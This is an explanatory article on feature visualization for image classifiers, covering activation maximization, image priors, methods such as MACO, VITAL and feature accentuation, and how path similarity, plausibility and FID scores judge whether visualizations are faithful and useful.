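# How to Measure Whether Feature Visualizations Work: Resemblance to the Target Class and Usefulness for Explaining Misclassified Images

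## What is a feature visualization, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A feature visualization is an image synthesized to show what some part of a vision network responds to. Researchers start from noise or a photograph and change the pixels step by step until that part responds strongly. The result might be a patch of fur, a tangle of curves or something close to a picture of a truck. People then use the image to draw conclusions about the network. Those conclusions can be wrong even when the image looks good, which is easy to overlook.

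Most of these networks are image classifiers, which take in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and output a score for each category on a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a version with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

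Each layer between the picture and the scores computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from the activations of the layer before. A neuron is one of these numbers at one position. In a convolutional network, the same small filter slides across the whole picture, and the grid of results from one filter is a channel. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post about the network GoogLeNet, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The network ends with a logit for each class, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. A researcher can visualize any of these units.

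In an example from *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a classifier labels a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. The paper's explanation is that the classifier misidentified the shop's wrinkled curtain as the side of a truck. Someone debugging the classifier would want an image that lets them discover this explanation or show that it is wrong.

### Activation maximization

Nearly all feature visualizations descend from one recipe, activation maximization, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009. In its general form it looks for

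$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; f_u(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $x$ is an image, $f_u(x)$ is the response of unit $u$ to it, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so the computer improves the image in small steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the basic step, without the penalty, as $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial f_u / \partial x$. The computer calculates how a small change in each pixel value would affect the response, moves every value slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this for 1,000 steps. Training a network uses the same machinery, but this procedure changes the image instead of the weights. It ends at one of many local maxima, so different starting points can produce different pictures of the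 same unit.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the recipe to ImageNet classes, with the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty. They maximized the class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Suppose a network with only two classes gives an image a logit of 2 for truck and 2 for barber shop, so each has a probability of 50%. If the barber-shop logit drops to −3, the truck probability passes 99%, though the truck logit has not changed. An image that maximizes the probability may therefore contain nothing that looks like a truck. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article behind Google's blog post, also got better-looking images from logits but were less sure why. Softmax may be harder to optimize through.

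### Why plain gradient ascent yields noise

Without the penalty, the optimization produces static, high-frequency speckle that excites the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and for small changes the network behaves almost linearly, so that $f_u(x+\delta) \approx f_u(x) + w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the gradient. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the response therefore has about the same effect as changing one number with an average-sized gradient by 1,500, yet each change is too small to see. Many tiny, uncoordinated changes thus raise the response faster than drawing a wheel would. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but a high value of $f_u$ doesn't require that.

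These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that change a network's answer. Olah and colleagues also suspect the operations inside the network that skip or merge positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They did not claim to understand the effect fully.

Feature visualization methods therefore use a penalty or, more generally, an image prior, which is any assumption that pushes the result toward natural images. The priors that need little computation penalize differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), blur the image as it develops, or jitter and rotate it at every step so that only patterns that survive a small shift can build up. Blurring and smoothing also remove real edges. These methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines squared-pixel and total-variation penalties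 with random transformations to visualize the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the classifier's activations into simpler components.

A much stronger prior restricts the search to images that a generative model trained on photographs can produce. The results look realistic, but the generator will draw wheels on a truck whether or not wheels matter to the truck logit, so the viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which come from the generator. Olah and colleagues make this objection, as do Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. It seems decisive whenever the aim is to learn about one particular network.

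Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the trade-off into a formula. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of natural images and $s(x)$ the unit's response. Among all distributions of images whose average response reaches a given level, the one that departs least from $p$ (by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution strays from another) is

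$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ rises with the level demanded and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms, and the most probable image under $q_\beta$ is the one that maximizes $s(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. That is activation maximization again, with $R(x) = -\log p(x)$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. So the ideal penalty is the improbability of the image, and every penalty in use is a rough substitute for a $p$ that nobody has.

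Even with the true $p$, maximization could produce an atypical image, because the most probable point of a distribution need not be a typical one. For example, a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is densest at its centre, but when $d$ is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. Zhou and colleagues consider this mismatch one of the faults of activation maximization. They instead sample from $q_\beta$, using a diffusion model as a learned image prior.

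### Five methods

Fourier parameterization, from Olah and colleagues, keeps the same objective but optimizes the coefficients of waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The method rescales the coefficients so that all frequencies carry equal energy. Broad shapes grow faster than speckle in these coordinates. The standard recipe runs for 2,560 steps and shifts, rescales and slightly rotates the image at each one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the optimization or also act as a prior by leading it to different maxima.

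MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization, goes further. Fel and colleagues found that Fourier visualizations of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, held far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They therefore fix the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images and optimize only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(x)| \text{ over natural images}$$

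Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\varphi$ the phases. The choice is based on psychophysics experiments in which people relied much more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects. MACO has no $\lambda$ to tune, and it uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the older method needed about a dozen. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a prediction.

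DeepInversion began with another purpose. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, wanted to train a new network from an old one without access to the original photographs, so they needed synthetic images that could stand in for them. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep a running mean and variance for each channel from training. DeepInversion minimizes an ordinary classification loss plus total-variation and squared-pixel penalties plus

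$$R_{\text{feature}}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \mu_\ell(x) - \hat{\mu}_\ell \rVert + \sum_{\ell} \lVert \sigma^2_\ell(x) - \hat{\sigma}^2_\ell \rVert$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma^2_\ell$ are the channel means and variances that a batch of synthetic images causes in layer $\ell$, and the hats mark the stored values. Those stored values pool every class in the training set. They are the same for a truck as for a barber shop, and only the classification loss tells the two apart.

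*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference images instead of maximizing an activation. The references are random training photographs of the class for a class output, or the image patches that most excite an inner unit. For each channel in a few chosen layers, the method sorts the activations from the synthetic image and from the references, then penalizes the squared difference between values of the same rank. This penalizes a picture with forty truck wheels, because it has too many high values in the wheel channels. For inner units, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, to exclude features that merely tend to accompany it, such as the grass around an animal. The loss also includes small total-variation and squared-pixel penalties. For a truck image, the basic loss doesn't include the truck logit, so the choice of reference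 photographs specifies the class.

Feature accentuation starts from the very photograph that needs explaining, $x_0$, and maximizes

$$f_u(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))) - \lambda\, \lVert f_\ell(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \rVert$$

over the Fourier coefficients $z$. The left term raises the unit's response. The right term keeps the activations in layer $\ell$ near those of the original, with the same random crop and noise $\tau$ applied to both images. If $\lambda$ is too small the whole picture dissolves into hallucination, and if it is too large nothing visible changes. *Feature Accentuation* recommends an early layer for $\ell$, since distances in pixel space gave only faint patterns and deep layers gave distortions. For the barber shop, $u$ is the truck logit, and the hope is that the curtain grows more truck-like while the rest stays put.

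None of the five searches the output of a generative model. All of them, though, take something from real images.

| Method | What it takes from real images | Units it can picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterization | colour correlations in the training set | any |
| MACO | one average magnitude spectrum | any |
| DeepInversion | channel means and variances stored in the network; no images | class outputs, in networks with batch normalization |
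| VITAL | a set of reference photographs or patches | any |
| Feature accentuation | the photograph under study | any |

The amounts differ enormously. An average spectrum says nothing about trucks in particular, whereas a folder of truck photographs says a great deal.

### Dataset examples and attribution maps

Synthesis is laborious, and two simpler tools compete with it. Any visualization method has to do better than these to be worth the trouble.

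Dataset examples are the real images that activate a unit most, found by running a large collection through the network and keeping the top few. They are realistic and varied, and they contain no noise introduced by an optimizer. However, the photographs with the highest truck logits will show roads, sky and number plates as well as trucks, so we can't tell from them which of these the logit depends on. Optimization can in principle separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, which is the main argument Olah and colleagues give for it. The collection may also lack an image that would reveal what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues argue that a hard cutoff tends to fill the selection with images that barely cleared it, so that a small shift in the threshold can change what the unit appears to represent.

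An attribution map is a heat map of the image regions that influenced an output. Simonyan and colleagues built an early one from the same gradient used in activation maximization. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel of a given photograph, which takes one backward pass through the network, and plotted the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. According to *Feature Accentuation*, attribution maps are used far more than feature visualizations because they concern the particular image that someone is puzzled by.

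Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the classification, but not what the model detected there. A heat map of the barber shop might highlight the curtain, but the viewer still wouldn't know why a curtain should count toward "truck". Fel and colleagues describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that such maps helped real users spot biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

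### Four goals

Researchers call a good visualization "interpretable" or "faithful", and they use these words for at least four goals. Each goal can be stated concretely for the truck logit.

- The image shows what the unit responds to in real images. Whatever pattern it displays also occurs in photographs, and raises the truck logit there.
- The image reflects this network and not the prior. If someone retrained the classifier to rely on wheels instead of side panels, the image would change to match.
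- People recognize it. Shown the image without a caption, they say "truck".
- It helps people do a task. Those who have seen it explain the barber-shop error correctly more often than those who have not.

Zhou and colleagues judge faithfulness by a high average response and interpretability by closeness to the distribution of natural images. Both criteria are imperfect proxies, since static can easily produce a high response and an image can resemble natural images without being informative.

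A visualization can easily meet one goal and fail the others. Plain gradient ascent uses no prior, so everything in the static it produces comes from this network. But the static doesn't look like any photograph, nobody would call it a truck, and it doesn't help explain the barber shop misclassification.

Suppose that the truck logit depends almost entirely on ribbed metal panels. People would easily recognize a realistic synthetic truck with a cab, wheels and a stretch of road. But the same image would serve equally well for a different network that depended on wheels, and someone using it to explain the barber-shop error would search the photograph for wheels and find none. Few people would recognize an image of only vertical ribs as a truck, but anyone comparing it with the barber-shop photograph would quickly notice the folds of the curtain. Recognizability and usefulness can therefore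 conflict, and a study that measures only recognizability will rank the synthetic truck above the ribs even though the ribs explain the error better.

Feature accentuation seems suited to this case because it alters the curtain itself, but it shows what would raise a logit from this starting point, which may not be what raised it originally. *Feature Accentuation* illustrates the problem with a photograph of an iguana. The school bus logit is among those the photograph suppresses most, yet accentuating it still produces something bus-like. The paper's remedy is to overlay an attribution map as a mask, so that changes appear only in regions that influenced the original response. If the map is right, this narrows the suspicion to the curtain in the barber shop image. Confirming it would still require covering the curtain and running the classifier again.

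## Does the network process a visualization as it processes real images?

A visualization of the truck class could raise the truck logit in a way that no photograph of a truck does. It might activate thousands of texture neurons that real trucks don't, and their combined effect might produce the same high score. We would then learn very little from the visualization about how the network processes photographs.

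In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behavior on real images. Because few people have a reason to do that, they also looked for the same mismatch in an unaltered network. People use visualizations to explain how a network handles photographs, so a good truck visualization should activate roughly the same neurons as truck photographs do, both at the truck logit and in the layers before it. Path similarity, which *Feature Accentuation* calls circuit coherence, measures this similarity.

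### The sanity check

To run the check, feed an image $x$ through the network and write down every activation in layer $\ell$ as one long vector. Do the same for another image $y$, replace the activations in each vector by their ranks, and correlate the ranks:

$$s_\ell(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)(t_k - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2 \, \sum_k (t_k - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the rank of neuron $k$ for image $x$, $t_k$ is its rank for image $y$, and the bars mark averages. This is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if the neurons rank in the same order for both images and is close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

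Geirhos and colleagues average $s_\ell$ over three kinds of pairs:

- $s^{\text{same}}_\ell$, for two photographs of one class, such as two trucks
- $s^{\text{diff}}_\ell$, for photographs of different classes, such as a truck and a barber shop
- $s^{\text{vis}}_\ell$, for a photograph and a visualization of its class

They then put the visualizations on a scale set by the photographs:

$$\text{score}_\ell = \frac{s^{\text{vis}}_\ell - s^{\text{diff}}_\ell}{s^{\text{same}}_\ell - s^{\text{diff}}_\ell}$$

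A score of 1 means that, inside the network, the visualization resembles a truck photograph as much as another truck photograph does, and a score of 0 means that it resembles one no more than a barber shop photograph does. For example, if trucks correlate with one another at 0.30 in some layer and with barber shops at 0.20, a visualization that correlates with trucks at 0.22 scores 0.2. The few layers in which the two baseline correlations differ by less than 0.01 were left out, because dividing by such a small difference would magnify tiny errors.

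The experiment used InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which has 138 layers and sublayers by the paper's count. It used visualizations of class logits because it is clear which photographs to compare them with, such as photographs of trucks for the truck logit. For a neuron in the middle of the network, nobody knows in advance which photographs to use.

Comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample. They drew 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each with the standard Fourier recipe, dropped the photographs that the network misclassified, and correlated only a fraction of the remaining pairs. Ten classes out of 1,000 is a small sample, but Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same results, and cosine similarity was fast enough to compute for every pair in the sample.

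### Results on InceptionV1

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means a visualization of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated things were. The score rose only in the last third. That rise is weak evidence for the method, because the optimization directly increases the class logit and the last layers are closest to that logit. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in a late layer can arise in different ways.

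Their objection concerns the middle layers, which researchers usually describe as responding to textures and parts of objects. The network should process a good visualization of a truck as it processes photos of trucks in these layers, if it does so in any layer. They don't object to unusual edges or colors in a visualization. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

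A low correlation is weak evidence that the network processes visualizations differently from real images, partly because the activation vectors are compared position by position. InceptionV1's largest layer produces 802,816 values, with 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions. A truck on the left of the frame and a truck on the right excite the same channels in different places, so their vectors correlate poorly even though the network applies the same filters to both. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, whereas Fourier visualizations repeat fragments of it all over the image, so some of the low score may reflect layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before correlating would show how much.

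The check also penalizes an image for isolating a feature that the classifier relies on. If a classifier relies on ribbed panels to recognize trucks, an accurate picture of bare ribs wouldn't activate the neurons that respond to sky, road and wheels in truck photographs, so its path similarity would be lower. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges a similar problem with its own penalty, since a visualization that reveals a spurious feature may have to depart from natural images. A low score is therefore a good reason to doubt a visualization, but it doesn't prove that the visualization is wrong.

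An anonymous reviewer suggested that the visualizations fail simply because they are unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the two baselines on two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection with the same classes, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10–15% in accuracy, and NINCO contains photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Pairs from the same class within each set still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. This rules out a mild shift from the training data as the explanation. Both sets consist of photographs, though, and a painting or a line drawing of a truck would be a fairer comparison for a synthetic picture. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that visualizations lie much further from the training data than NINCO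 does.

### Images that outscore photographs

*Feature Accentuation* applied the check to images that start from a photograph. The experiment again used InceptionV1, with 50 random classes and all 1,751 validation photographs from those classes that the network classified correctly. The researchers accentuated each photograph toward its own class for 100 steps at each of five penalty strengths, $\lambda = 0, 1, 2, 5$ and $10$. They used Pearson correlation, which works on the activations themselves instead of their ranks. They averaged each accentuation's correlations with the real images of its class, excluding its source photograph, with which it would correlate highly for trivial reasons. They also averaged each real image's correlations with the other real images in its class.

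Conventional visualizations did badly, as they had for Geirhos and colleagues. On average, the accentuations correlated more closely with the real images of their class than those images did with one another, and *Feature Accentuation* calls these accentuations "super-natural".

With no penalty, the images became more like conventional visualizations and their scores fell. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but poorer ones in late layers, and a moderate penalty worked best overall. The layer where the penalty was applied made only a small difference, with the earliest and latest layers tested doing slightly worse than the others.

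Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reached a similar result without starting from a photograph. They define a prototype as an image that maximizes a class logit while keeping the network's activations close to natural ones. They optimize the pixels directly, starting from an image for which the network gives every class about the same probability. They then raise the chosen logit for 512 steps, penalizing differences between neighboring pixels and randomly rescaling, rotating and shifting the image at each step.

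The test covered 11 randomly chosen classes and compared each prototype's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation across all layers, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.07.

| Network | Prototypes | Photographs of the class | Photographs of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| InceptionV1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

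On the 0-to-1 scale of the original check, the ResNet-18 averages would put the prototypes at $(0.54 - 0.41)/(0.50 - 0.41) \approx 1.4$, though their average correlation is only 0.04 higher than that of photographs. The lead was also uneven across layers, with prototypes correlating better than photographs in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of InceptionV1's 224.

For comparison, Tagade and Rumbelow also show Fourier-recipe visualizations of three classes. Those images correlated with the class average at 0.22 to 0.33, lower than even photographs of other classes did. They attribute this to the Fourier coordinates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because *Feature Accentuation* also optimizes Fourier coefficients and its images pass. The starting image and the penalty seem at least as important.

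They tried 125 combinations of rescaling, rotation and shifting and kept the one with the highest path similarity on ResNet-18. They did this tuning on the goldfish class, which was not among the 11 test classes. Even so, a method selected for its path similarity will tend to have good path similarity, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be for a method developed without the score. The score also barely distinguished between the five best combinations, which all scored between 0.560 and 0.564 even though one allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and another up to 180.

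### The arithmetic of beating a photograph

It sounds paradoxical that an artificial image could be processed more like a truck than real trucks are. It is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that each photograph of a class causes activations

$$a_i = c + \varepsilon_i$$

where $c$ is a pattern common to the class and $\varepsilon_i$ is independent noise, meaning everything peculiar to that photograph (its background, lighting and camera angle). Let the pattern and the noise have the same variance $\sigma^2$ across the neurons of a layer. Two photographs then correlate at

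$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = 0.50$$

because they have only $c$ in common. The bare pattern correlates with each photograph at

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71$$

The class pattern correlates more strongly with the photographs than they do with each other because it has no noise of its own. An image with noise can also exceed the similarity between photographs. If an accentuation strengthens the class pattern by half and leaves the noise of its photograph unchanged, its correlation with the other photographs rises from 0.50 to about 0.59. The similarity between photographs of one class is therefore a sensible reference point for visualizations, but not the upper bound that Geirhos and colleagues describe.

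Given the arithmetic, beating a photograph no longer suggests a special achievement, but the super-natural result is still somewhat informative. Conventional visualizations also raise the class logit, yet they don't correlate with photographs in this way, so the accentuations must have gained at least part of their extra logit through patterns that real images of the class also produce.

Tagade and Rumbelow compared images with the class average, in which most of the noise cancels out. An image containing only the class pattern would therefore correlate with that average at nearly 1. On that scale, the prototypes' 0.54 is only slightly better than the 0.50 of an ordinary photograph.

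Their figures also suggest that an image could score highly without resembling its class. Photographs of other classes correlated with the class average at 0.41, so most of what the average contains is common to photographs in general. If we extend the model by splitting $c$ into a part shared by every class and a part specific to this one, the shared part accounts for $0.41/0.50 = 82\%$ of the variance of the class average. An image that produced only the shared part, with nothing truck-like in it, would correlate with the truck average at $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91$, which is higher than the score for photographs of trucks. This estimate is crude because it treats averages over many layers as if they came from one, and perhaps no image produces exactly that pattern. A heavily blurred photograph of nothing in particular would be a simple control to run beside any prototype. If it scored highly,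 a prototype's high score would not be good evidence that it resembles its class.

### What a high score leaves open

Correlation doesn't measure how strongly the neurons respond. If an image made every neuron in a layer respond ten times as strongly as a truck photograph does, the two sets of activations would correlate perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues report that feature visualizations usually cause much larger activations than natural images do, so the score leaves out one of the main differences between the two.

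Tagade and Rumbelow therefore added a measure that keeps the strength of the response, the L1 distance

$$D(x) = \sum_\ell \lVert \bar a_\ell - a_\ell(x) \rVert_1$$

where $\bar a_\ell$ is the class average in layer $\ell$ and the double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences over the neurons. Prototypes lay closer to the class average than photographs did in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and in 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1. This is useful evidence that they don't merely have the right pattern at an absurd strength. The L1 distance has the other weakness, however. An image close to the average of anything has an advantage over individual photographs, which scatter around it.

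Both measures also count every neuron equally. A neuron that responds to grass counts as much as one that decides the class, even if the grass neuron has no effect on the logit. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case in which every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and the unit under study responds only to the grass. A visualization with a realistic cow on realistic grass would pass the check, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. They therefore call passing the check necessary but not sufficient, though the bare-ribs example suggests that it may not even be necessary.

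Tagade and Rumbelow did go beyond the score and tried to predict errors from their prototypes. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognize gowns better on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet and found accuracies of 72.5% and 60%. With 50 photographs per group, that difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance could easily account for it. (An accuracy of 72.5% isn't possible with exactly 50 photographs, so the sets were presumably a little different in size.)

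Their other prediction did better. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, contained much less of a face than the gown prototype did, so they predicted that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was also in the picture. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability for "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This is the kind of explanation we want for a misclassified image. But Tagade and Rumbelow made the predictions themselves and did not check whether someone looking at low-scoring visualizations, or at photographs of graduates, would have made the same ones. So the example doesn't show that path similarity made the prototypes useful.

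Typical-looking prototypes may also hide some of the features a network has learned. For a contest in finding planted faults, described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the logit objective with one based on cosine similarity because they had found that maximizing the logit tended to hide subtler features, including planted faults, under the stronger natural features of the class. A fault is by definition not typical of the class, so an image that the network processes in the typical way may not reveal it.

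More recent work has used internal similarity in narrower ways. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which concerns networks that analyze tissue slides, measures the distance between a visualization and the real images of its class in a network's feature space. Memory limits restricted this to the final features, which is unfortunate because even the Fourier visualizations did fairly well in the late layers of InceptionV1.

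VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, directly optimizes internal agreement, so a high path similarity would partly result from the optimization itself and would need support from a measure that VITAL does not optimize. Görgün and colleagues also plotted the activations of five dog breeds in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50. The Fourier visualizations collapsed to a single point far from any real dog image, while those from DeepInversion fell within the correct breeds' clusters. Yet they found it hard to recognize a dog in the DeepInversion images, so a visualization can apparently produce activations close to those of real images and still mean little to a viewer.

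*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on attribution maps, makes the most careful use of this idea. It compares the activations for a perturbed image with those for the original at each layer, using mean squared error as well as cosine similarity so that differences in activation strength count. It treats a close match only as evidence that the activations stayed near their original values, and uses a separate intervention to establish that the output depends on particular features. Studies of feature visualizations could also test these two claims separately.

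Even if a visualization passed every version of the check, a viewer could not be sure of predicting the unit's response to a new photograph. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a viewer who knows the images that make a unit respond most and least, along with the two response values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$, and no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. The proof constructs pairs of functions that have the same extremes but different values in between. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between the two images and then rises. The other rises immediately and reaches its maximum by halfway, where the two differ by the full range.

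This is a worst case, and they leave open how often trained networks behave this way. Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. That seems right, and the weakness is a reason to treat a visualization as one source of evidence among several rather than to discard it.

Path similarity doesn't measure whether a person learns anything from a visualization, which *Feature Accentuation* tests separately with human participants. An unaltered photograph of a truck, used as a visualization, scores 1 on average because it is one of the photographs that set the scale. Feature accentuation with a very large penalty also returns the original photograph, which passes the check but adds nothing to what the viewer already had.

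The path experiment did not test misclassified images. It used only photographs that the network had classified correctly and accentuated each toward its own class. If someone accentuates the misclassified barber shop photograph toward "truck", the result might correlate well with photographs of trucks, but those photographs don't contain the curtain. Comparing the result with the barber shop photograph itself is more relevant. *Feature Accentuation* did measure the correlation between accentuations and their starting photographs, and it rose with the penalty, but it would be highest for an unchanged image.

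## How close are visualizations to real images of the target class?

Path similarity measures agreement layer by layer. The MACO and VITAL papers instead report class similarity, a single distance between visualizations and real images of the target class. Comparing pixels wouldn't work, because two photographs of the same truck differ at almost every pixel if the camera moves slightly. Both papers therefore run all the images through a network and compare the activations, usually called features. The choice of network affects the result and can reverse the ranking of two methods.

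### The plausibility score

Fel and colleagues proposed the plausibility score together with MACO. To score a truck visualization $x$, they compute its features in the network's intermediate layers, do the same for real photographs of trucks, and keep the distance to the nearest one:

$$P(x) = \min_{x' \in D_c} \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of photographs of class $c$ and $h$ gives the features. A lower score is better. The method comes from work on detecting inputs unlike anything in a network's training data.

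The score depends only on the nearest photograph, so a visualization that resembles one odd picture of a truck can score as well as one that resembles many. A copy of a training photograph would get a perfect score of 0, and so would a set of ten identical copies, because the score doesn't measure variety. This lack of a variety measure seems acceptable here, since someone debugging a classifier needs an informative image more than a varied set.

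The scores have no natural scale. A network with larger activations gives larger distances, so scores from different networks aren't comparable. The benchmark also doesn't include how far a new photograph of a truck typically lies from its nearest neighbor, which would help readers interpret the scores.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to judge image generators, compares two sets of images instead of scoring one image at a time. Researchers pass both sets through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the 2,048 features just before its logits. They summarize each set by the mean of its features and their covariance, a matrix that describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Then they compute

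$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, $r$ marks the real images and $g$ the generated ones, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A score of 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to

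$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in photographs of trucks. One method produces the perfect average truck every time, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0. Another produces trucks as varied as real ones but shifted by a full standard deviation, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Both have an FID of 1. For explaining a classifier, the average truck might be exactly what we want, while the shifted trucks all misstate the feature, and FID can't tell us which method we have.

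FID also depends on the scale of the features. If a network's activations were ten times as large, every FID computed from them would be a hundred times as large.

### MACO's benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and with direct pixel optimization on two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and a convolutional network, ResNetV2. The scores come from 500 visualizations, each maximizing the logit of one ImageNet class. Lower is better for every score.

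| Measure | Network | MACO | Fourier | Pixel optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 |
| Plausibility | ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| Plausibility | ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 230.68 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| FID | ViT | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |

MACO has the best score in every row, but its lead over Fourier is larger in plausibility (19% to 40% lower) than in FID (2% to 8% lower). On FlexiViT, pixel optimization has a slightly better FID than Fourier but a slightly worse plausibility score, so second place depends on the measure. The table gives no error bars, so a gap as small as the one between 250.25 and 247.12 may be due to chance.

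Fel and colleagues also ran an ablation of MACO on FlexiViT, removing one more component in each row. The transparency mask hides parts of the image that the optimization barely changed.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without cropping | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
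| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the random transformations more than doubled the logit for both methods and moved the images further from photographs by both distance measures. Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between optimizing the logit and staying close to natural images.

Without cropping and noise, MACO has a worse FID than Fourier without transformations (324.5 against 312.5) and only slightly better plausibility. So MACO's fixed magnitudes improve FID only in combination with the transformations, mostly the cropping.

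This second table also gives different values for the same methods on the same network. MACO's plausibility score on FlexiViT is 571.68 here and 1473 in the main benchmark, while Fourier's is 673.3 here and 1815 there. A change of units can't explain this, because the two scores shrink by different factors. MACO's FID advantage over Fourier is also 19% here and 8% in the benchmark. It isn't clear what changed, so I would trust the order of the methods more than the size of the gap.

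Fel and colleagues left out methods that search the output of a generative model, arguing that these would inevitably score better. The decision is fair, but it implies that both distances reward a strong image prior. A weaker version of the same problem affects the methods they included. MACO's borrowed magnitudes make its images resemble photographs in one respect before the network under study has any influence.

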